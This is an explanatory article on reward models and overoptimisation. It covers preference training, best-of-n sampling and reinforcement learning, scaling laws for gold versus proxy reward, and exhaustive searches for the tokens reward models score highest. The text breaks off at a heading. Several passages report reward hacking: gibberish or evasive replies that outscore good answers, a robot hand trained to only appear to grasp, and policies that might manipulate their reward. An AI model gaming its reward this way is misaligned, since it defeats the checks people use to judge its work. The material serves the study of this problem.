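# Searching for inputs that a reward model scores too highly

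## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to search for inputs it scores highly?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the reply. Developers of language models build reward models because nobody has a formula for a good reply. People can usually pick the better of two replies, but they are slow and expensive, and training needs far more judgments than a team could collect by hand. A reward model imitates those judgments and can supply as many as training needs. The method that uses reward models this way, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one component in a longer series of training stages.

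The imitation is never exact, so some answers score well for reasons that have little to do with their quality. A direct way to find them is to hold a prompt fixed and search for the highest-scoring answer, which may not look like language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports gibberish that outscores good answers.

### From preference pairs to a score

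The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one somebody preferred. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two candidate summaries and asked which was better. The summaries came from the language model being trained, the post's original author and baseline systems. The group released 64,832 of these comparisons. Many teams offer labellers a scale instead of a plain choice, and Lambert describes scales with five and eight steps, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Teams often reduce these ratings to a win and a loss before training.

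The mark records only that one answer beat another, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. The mark is also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work throughout the project. Labellers still agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

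To build a scorer from pairs, developers usually start from an existing language model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and the like. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) puts the vocabulary at about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. The last layer of an ordinary language model produces one number for every token in the vocabulary, and those numbers determine how likely each token is to come next. As *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* explains, developers replace that layer with one that produces a single number, the reward.

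At this point the network's scores are arbitrary. Training ties them to the preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has some positive strength, and that item A beats item B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is $e^r$, where $r$ is a score that can take any value, the assumption becomes

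$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A to that prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds in A's favour by $e$, about 2.7.

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's actual choice:

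$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the network gives 2.0 to the chosen answer and 0.5 to the rejected one. The difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs, and the pairs where the rejected answer scores much higher than the chosen one have the most influence. A pair in the right order with a difference of 5 has little influence, because its loss is only 0.007 and can hardly fall further.

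### Scores compare answers to one prompt only

The loss contains the difference between two scores and nothing else about them. Take any quantity $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to the score of every answer to that prompt. Then

$$\big[r(x,A) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,B) + C(x)\big] = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

and every probability and every loss stays as it was. In the example above, scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the labeller's choice exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.5. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined" for the same reason: infinitely many reward models fit the same data equally well.

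So if a poem scores 12 and an answer to a tax question scores 3, the scores don't show which is better. A negative score also doesn't mean that an answer is bad, because researchers often pick the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the dataset's reference summaries averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted theirs so that the language model's answers averaged zero before any optimisation. Shifting every score by the same amount makes graphs easier to compare, but it doesn't change the differences between prompts.

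Eisenstein and colleagues needed something stronger because they wanted to combine several reward models, for example by taking the median of their scores. The median is meaningless if each network has its own offset for each prompt, so they added a small term to the loss that penalises the squared sum of the two scores in a pair. This pulls the average of the two scores towards zero.

A score alone therefore doesn't show that a search has succeeded. A score of 40 is high if good answers to the same prompt get 15, but not if they get 45. The natural comparison is with a reference answer, a good answer to the same prompt whose score the search tries to beat.

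### The policy and the two uses of a score

The language model that writes the answers is the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, one token at a time:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{l} \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

where $y_l$ is the $l$-th token of answer $y$ and $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before it. The base policy, $\pi_0$, is the policy before anyone optimises it against the reward model.

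Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats with answers from the updated policy, so the text that the reward model scores keeps changing during training.

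Researchers measure the size of the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the new policy than under the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If every answer from the new policy is ten times as likely as it was under the base policy, the divergence is 2.3 nats. Because the average is over the new policy's own answers, text that the base policy would almost never have written adds a great deal. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Even 60,000 samples, the largest number that Gao and colleagues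 tried, reach only about 10 nats.

In reinforcement learning it is common to charge the policy for this movement. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is called the KL penalty because its average over the policy's answers is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become a thousand times likelier than it was under the base policy loses about 0.7 points. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, express the same restraint as a limit $K$ on the divergence, and look for the policy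 with the highest average score among those that stay below it.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score being optimised, and the gold reward is the measure of real quality that researchers check it against. The two differ partly because a reward model only approximates its labellers' choices, and partly because those labellers, working in a controlled setting, are a stand-in for the people who will use the product. Lambert thinks even a nearly perfect reward model can at best correlate with what those users want.

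Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF the proxy reward is the target, and with enough optimisation the gold reward typically rises for a while and then stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may earn high proxy rewards even on new prompts, because the problem lies in what the reward measures.

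Checking a proxy requires some access to the gold reward, and collecting enough human judgments is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense with a synthetic setup that others have since copied. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then compute the gold reward of any answer at almost no cost. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.

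This arrangement makes careful measurement possible, but the gold model is also a network that makes errors, and there is no particular reason to trust it on strange text. For reward models trained on real preferences, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead used human judges and large language models prompted to compare answers.

### Why search is a harder test than accuracy

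A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. In the searches described here, the prompt stays fixed and the task is to find the answer that maximises the score. In the better-known attacks on chatbots, someone instead rewrites the prompt to draw out a forbidden reply. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack on a reward model as successful if it yields two answers to the same prompt that the proxy reward and the gold reward rank in opposite orders.

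With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ possible answers just ten tokens long, and hardly any of them resemble something a person would write. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both search the space of possible answers, but they start from text that the base policy is likely to produce. Other methods drop that restriction and change tokens directly.

Researchers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held out from training, without any search. The model's accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. If it were accurate on every possible pair, a search would have nothing to exploit, because the highest-scoring answer would also be the best one. But measured accuracy is an average over the pairs in the test set, which contains ordinary answers, so it gives very little information about how the model scores rare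 ones.

A reward model can rank random pairs of answers almost perfectly and still select terrible answers when the search is large. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a policy's answers is terrible but outscores every good answer, and that the reward model ranks all other pairs correctly. About one random pair in 5,000 includes such an answer, so the model's accuracy is roughly 99.98%. Best-of-16 samples 16 answers per prompt and keeps the one that scores highest, so it returns a terrible answer on fewer than two prompts in a thousand. Best-of-60,000 does so on more than 99% of prompts, because its samples almost always include at least one.

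Real reward models show signs of this. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seeds used in training. At each size, the standard deviation of their accuracies on held-out pairs of summaries was less than one percentage point. Yet when two reward models whose initial training on general text had used different seeds scored the same 16 samples, they gave different samples the highest score more than half the time. Some of these disagreements could be near-ties between decent summaries. But reward models with a different initial training also gave the top-scoring summaries markedly lower scores than the original reward model did, which suggests that choosing a reward model's top-scoring summary partly selects for that model's errors.

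Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and policy quality more directly. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, treated each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, and optimised policies against all of them. Accuracy predicted policy quality with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, which optimises harder. However, reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality.

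Benchmark scores may mislead because the test sets contain the wrong kind of answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks rank existing answers, often from other models, whereas in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Wen and colleagues built test pairs from the answers of the model they were going to optimise, but this did not consistently improve the predictions. That is perhaps unsurprising, since the pairs still contained ordinary samples rather than answers found by searching for high scores.

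The same gap appeared in image recognition years earlier. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took a network that misread fewer than 1% of ordinary handwritten digits and searched for images that would raise its confidence. They found patterns that no person would recognise as digits but that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

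## What happens to real quality as the search gets harder?

Overoptimisation, in which real quality rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, needs no more than three possible answers. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, imagines a prompt to which the base policy can give only these:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
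|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. A and B have a little of this feature (0.2 and 0.3), and C has it in full (1.0). C is the worst of the three answers, but the spurious feature lifts its score just above A's.

This is a good proxy by the usual tests. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88 across the base policy's answers. For two different answers drawn at random, it scores the better one higher 92% of the time, because the base policy rarely produces C.

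Best-of-$n$ returns C whenever at least one of the $n$ samples is C, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. It returns B only if every sample is B, which has probability $0.49^n$, and otherwise it returns A.

| n | Returns A | Returns B | Returns C | Expected quality | Expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.84 | 0.613 |
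| 16 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.76 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.47 | 0.637 |

The first few samples help because they make it unlikely that B is the only choice. After four samples, little of that benefit remains to be gained, and each further sample is mainly another chance to draw C. With 19 or more samples, the selected answer is worse on average than one picked at random. This decline doesn't show in the proxy reward, which rises by 0.01 between 16 and 100 samples while true quality falls by 0.30.

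Gans wrote the example with reinforcement learning in mind, where the same thing happens. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Expected quality is then 0.86 at $\beta = 0.05$, 0.78 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.55 at $\beta = 0.005$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives C nearly all the probability and expected quality approaches 0.4.

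### Human ratings of ever more optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues reported this rise and fall in human judgements in 2020. They used PPO to train a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.10$ the policy ended up 3.8 nats from where it started, at 0.07 it moved 9.4 nats, and at 0.05 it moved 19. The most extreme policy moved about 250 nats. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

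In this study, light optimisation produced better summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. The overoptimised 250-nat policy wrote long, poor summaries full of quirks, but they weren't gibberish and still gave the rough gist of the post.

The group also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples on three reward models and on ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward models, and at a much lower level, so the reward models, though flawed, were better targets for optimisation in this experiment.

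In the same study, the larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs when both summaries came from a policy trained only to imitate human-written ones, but on 62.3% when both came from the policy trained with human feedback. The labellers' agreement with each other also dropped, from 70.8% to about 60%. Much of the reward model's decline therefore probably reflects harder choices rather than worse scoring of optimised text, since the optimised policy's summaries were more alike in quality.

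This is the most direct evidence on the question because people judged the quality, but it comes from one task and an early reward model. Collecting the training comparisons alone took labellers thousands of hours, work that Gao and colleagues avoided by using their gold model.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Studies of overoptimisation usually plot quality against the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n, researchers can calculate this divergence with the formula already given instead of measuring it, and the formula has a short derivation.

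Rank all the base policy's answers to a prompt by proxy reward, and let $u$ be the share of them that score below a given answer. A single random sample is equally likely to land anywhere between $u = 0$ and $u = 1$. The best of $n$ samples lands at $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, because any one of the $n$ samples can land there and the other $n-1$ must all land lower. Best-of-n therefore makes an answer at position $u$ exactly $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

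$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ samples. Stiennon and colleagues give the formula in an appendix, which later studies used as their source. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. With only a few possible answers, the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives. In the three-answer example with $n = 4$, it is 0.47 nats instead of 0.64.

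For large $n$ the formula is close to $\log n - 1$, so doubling the number of samples adds only about 0.7 nats.

### Two curves for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a main policy with 1.2 billion parameters that answered a wide variety of written instructions. The gold model's labels contained no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as better. They kept 10% of the labelled pairs for testing and trained the proxies on the rest. They ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, except in one experiment on the penalty itself, which left the policy free to overoptimise.

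They expressed the results in terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The square root is natural because divergence grows with the square of a small change. Shifting a normal distribution by $s$ standard deviations, for example, costs $s^2/2$ nats. The gain in gold reward over the base policy followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bo}n} - \beta_{\text{bo}n}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

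The first curve is for best-of-n and the second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the measurements, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. $\alpha$ determines how steeply quality climbs at first, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the climb turns into a decline.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, then by the formula 1,000 samples would keep 95% of the largest gain and 60,000 would keep 66%. The gain would disappear only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. This decline is much gentler than in the three-answer example, where one answer in fifty was a trap.

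The group chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well. Few results in this area have passed such a test. Still, the curves describe the data and aren't derived from a theory. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite, but the group kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory curve for the proxy reward, although the reward looked roughly proportional to $d$.

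Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to pass it. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that, at equal proxy reward, labellers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, though PPO had moved further from the base policy. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A policy can diverge in ways that affect neither reward, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect on reward while adding little divergence. A limit in nats that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

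### Larger reward models and more data

As the proxies grew larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, so the decline in real quality set in more slowly. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size. A larger proxy therefore did little to make real quality rise faster at first, but quality rose for longer and reached a higher peak.

More data also raised the gold reward and narrowed its gap to the proxy reward, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance, and repeating the data made little difference. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Averaged over proxies of different sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, but 0.655 after a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to beat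 chance. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and the group warned that it might be a quirk of their setup.

Newer results count against their guess that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs should withstand the same amount of optimisation, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. Their own evidence for it was weak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that output their verdicts as text, some of them after writing out their reasoning. The ones that reasoned did better on a fixed test but usually produced worse policies, as scored by a learned gold model. Reward models stopped partway through training sometimes worked better than finished ones. Accuracy on familiar data wasn't enough to predict how well a reward model would work in training. Increasing the reward model's size did help, even once it was larger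 than the policy.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from better answers and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result is evidence against the idea that a more capable policy automatically exploits its reward model faster.

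The fitted curve also suggests what fresh human labels could be worth. Suppose developers divide a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d) + \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$$

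The last term is the benefit of retraining, which grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two adds as much benefit as going from two to four. The group derived this from the curve but didn't test it, and it must stop holding when the rounds become very short.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy can't explain these results on its own. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Among answers with a proxy reward of $c$, the average gold reward is then

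$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, half of each extra point is real and half is noise. Quality is then lower than the score, but it still rises whenever the score does, so under these assumptions overoptimisation wastes effort without doing harm.

The measured gold reward did fall, so the errors must have some other form. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation moves the policy away from the kind of answers the proxy was trained on. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. That rule works until the search reaches answers longer than any in the data. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They attribute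 most of $\beta$ to failures of this kind and part of the shortfall in $\alpha$ to plain noise. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but no experiment in the paper separates the two causes.

The three-answer example shows the same effect with a single answer. The proxy underrates both common answers and overrates the rare one, so choosing the highest-scoring answer means choosing the overrated one. Whether a KL penalty can limit the effect of such errors also depends on how rare and how large they are. The policy itself might also work out how to manipulate the reward. The group didn't expect this from their models, but warned that the curves might not hold for policies capable of it. That warning matters more now than in 2022 because policies have become much more capable.

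### How much search a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. With $M$ comparisons to learn from and a limit of $K$ nats on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

A larger $K$ brings no further gain when there is little data, and neither does more data when $K$ is small.

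The formula comes from a simplified model in which every possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any one prompt makes a share $p$ of those answers relevant. The policy can't gain more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Shifting a normal distribution by $s$ standard deviations takes $s^2/2$ nats, so $K$ nats allow a shift of at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The data also limit the gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and on average no more than $2pM$ of these suit the prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other answers. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, so even a perfect ranking of the $m$ answers that suit the prompt could gain no more than that.

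A simple procedure comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of this upper limit when both data and divergence are plentiful. It takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair, which uses up the $M$ comparisons. Without labelling errors, this gives a complete ranking, and the policy can choose the best relevant answer it is allowed to reach. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, but the pattern takes more comparisons to become clear.

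The divergence limit should therefore grow with $\log M$. Doubling the number of comparisons supports at most about 0.7 extra nats, and doubling the number of samples in best-of-n adds the same amount of divergence. So the number of samples worth drawing can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The theory shows where the gains stop, but it doesn't predict the decline in quality that follows. In the proof, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, so raising its average raises expected quality by the same amount. Trained reward models are not ideal estimators, and the damage from excessive search depends on the kinds of errors they make.

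Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law about data. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. For their smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. The results were similar when they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning, and the fit remained good after random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

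The experiment shows convincingly that the returns to data diminish quickly, but the exact formula is less certain. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted that proxy slightly better than the proposed law. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was statistically clear only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the measured benefit may therefore come from seeing more kinds of prompt. The group trained no policies and used no human preferences, and they name both as next steps.

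### When the gold reward comes from another network

Apart from the human ratings of summaries, all of these measurements rely on a gold model that is itself a trained network and can misjudge answers. Gao and colleagues print an example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, best-of-n returned the right answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48 and the proxy at 0.23. With 30,000 samples, it returned a pothole, described as a weakness in the road that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The proxy scored this answer at 0.95, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The group points out that single questions are much messier than averages, but the averages are computed from scores like these.

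The more serious difficulty is that the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels, so it also learns to score highly whatever the gold model overrates. If a proxy copied the gold model perfectly, the experiment would show no overoptimisation, even if the search had found nonsense that both models rate highly. These experiments measure only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so they probably understate the gap between the proxy and real quality. The two models may also share errors because they were built in similar ways. In the 2022 experiments both used the GPT-3 architecture, and the group named correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to real settings. Aouad and colleagues took the gold model and the proxies from different model families, which should reduce this overlap, but they still trained the proxies on the gold model's labels.

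The opposite error is also possible. If a gold model gives lower scores to good answers just because they are unusual, quality will seem to fall earlier than it does.

Human labels don't completely remove the problem, because people can only choose what looks better to them. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model that imitates people's choices will give such a trick a high score, so comparing a proxy with that gold model can't reveal it.

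Answers to mathematics problems can be checked without a learned judge because they are either right or wrong. In a small informal experiment, a researcher had weak language models write many solutions to each problem in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Classifiers trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions then picked the most convincing solution to each of 1,000 new problems. As the classifiers had more solutions to choose from, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell. This matches the pattern seen with gold models, but here it can't be an artifact of one. However, a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and selecting solutions is much simpler than training a policy.

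The researcher also tried a deliberately bad reward, which mixed the classifier's score with a small preference for solutions that a stronger model rated as wrong. With the right mix, the share of correct answers dropped sharply before the original classifier's score fell much. The solutions that the weak classifier scored almost equally well included many wrong ones.

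## Which answers score highest when every token is tried?

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can miss high-scoring answers that the base policy almost never produces. For very short answers, researchers can avoid this by scoring every possible answer. In 2025, Christian and colleagues did this for one-token answers. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. The tokens came from many languages and included pieces of code, emoji, blank space and control tokens.

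An exhaustive search can't get stuck at a local maximum, so the top-ranked token is certain to be the highest-scoring one-token answer. But the method is only practical for very short answers. At a thousand answers a second, scoring all 256,000 of Gemma's tokens takes about four minutes, while scoring every pair would take about two years.

The group chose ten open reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Nine were in its top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Five developers built the ten models, using Gemma 2 for four and versions of Llama 3 for six.

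### The top and bottom of the lists

The very top of the lists looks sensible. Eight of the ten models gave their highest score to some form of "love", and the other two to "LIFE" and "freedom". Further down, the lists diverge. Here are the leading words for two models from the same developer, with variants in capitals, spacing and punctuation counted as one word:

| Gemma model, 2 billion parameters | Score | Llama model, 3 billion parameters | Score |
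|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.59 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| sonder | 4.22 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| Wonder | 4.19 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
| HOPE | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |

The writer John Koenig coined the word "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Christian and colleagues think the Gemma list suggests an emotional picture of what people value, while the Llama list suggests a more individualistic one.

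The bottoms of the two lists differ more. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores, around −9.6, to slurs and to words for rape and murder. The Llama model gave its lowest score, −11.4, to `.assertFalse`, a fragment of program code, and many other tokens near the bottom were also code. The group suggested that training for harmlessness had affected the Gemma model more strongly, and training for helpfulness the Llama model. That explanation now looks doubtful. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reports that the developer had used the same preference data for both models, and traces differences in values like "love" against "freedom" to the underlying language models.

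The list for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ranked 17th on the leaderboard, contains plain errors. The second-highest answer out of about 128,000 was an end-of-text marker, which amounts to no answer at all. The code fragment `.Nullable` came sixth, ahead of "happiness", and two more pieces of code were in the top twenty. So even trying every one-token answer can turn up worthless answers that score higher than good ones. The group prints this list in an appendix and doesn't discuss these entries.

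### How far the rankings agree

The models' raw scores are on different scales. The average token scored −30.4 on one model and +16.6 on another. The group therefore compared rankings, using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A pair here is any two answers that appear in both rankings. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

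Over the whole vocabulary, every pair of reward models had a positive tau, but the strength of agreement varied widely. Models close to each other on the leaderboard tended to rank tokens similarly, and models that shared a base language model were slightly more similar still. Together these two factors explained 80% of the variation. However, the sample had only ten models, and the three ranked highest were all Gemma models with 27 billion parameters, so the effects of rank, size and base model can't be separated with much confidence.

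All ten models gave most tokens low scores and a few tokens much higher ones. They also made finer distinctions among good answers than among bad ones. The group measured this with AFINN-111, a word list that rates emotional tone from −5 to 5. For "the greatest thing ever", scores rose with the rating, and in eight of the ten models they rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. For "the worst thing ever", negative words scored higher and the slope was steeper among them, although this was clear in only five models.

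Christian and colleagues compare the reversal to a framing effect in people. Suppose one holiday has many attractions and many drawbacks, and another has few of either. People tend to pick the first holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. The group worries that reward models may learn to distinguish poorly among harmful answers because labellers pick the better answer, not the worse one. A simpler explanation is that positive words are plausible answers to the first prompt and negative words to the second, so the models may just be giving widely varying scores to tokens that could answer the prompt and similar scores to the rest.

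Many tokens scored low for both the "best" and "worst" prompts, and a few scored high for both, so the reward models did not treat "worst" as the opposite of "best". The tokens that scored high for both included "sonder" and replies that avoid the question, such as "depends" and "impossible". A policy could exploit this by giving the same evasive reply to many different prompts. Some other high scorers make no sense as answers, such as "recursion" and "Belgium", which were among the tokens with the highest combined scores on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

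### Higher scores for common words

The group also matched tokens to word frequencies from the British National Corpus, a large sample of written and spoken English. More frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst".

Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, which could explain the first two results. After the group controlled for emotional tone, the preference for common words remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Tone therefore explains much of the pattern for "best" but not for "worst".

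Christian and colleagues liken this to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency of people to like things more after seeing them often. They suspect that the effect comes from the base language model, which gives common words high probabilities. If so, the reward partly reflects what the base policy was already likely to produce, which they suggest may contribute to the generic style of chatbots. They tested neither idea. Frequency also can't fully explain the scores, since one model placed the rare words "felicity" and "sonder" near the top.

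### Comparison with a crowd

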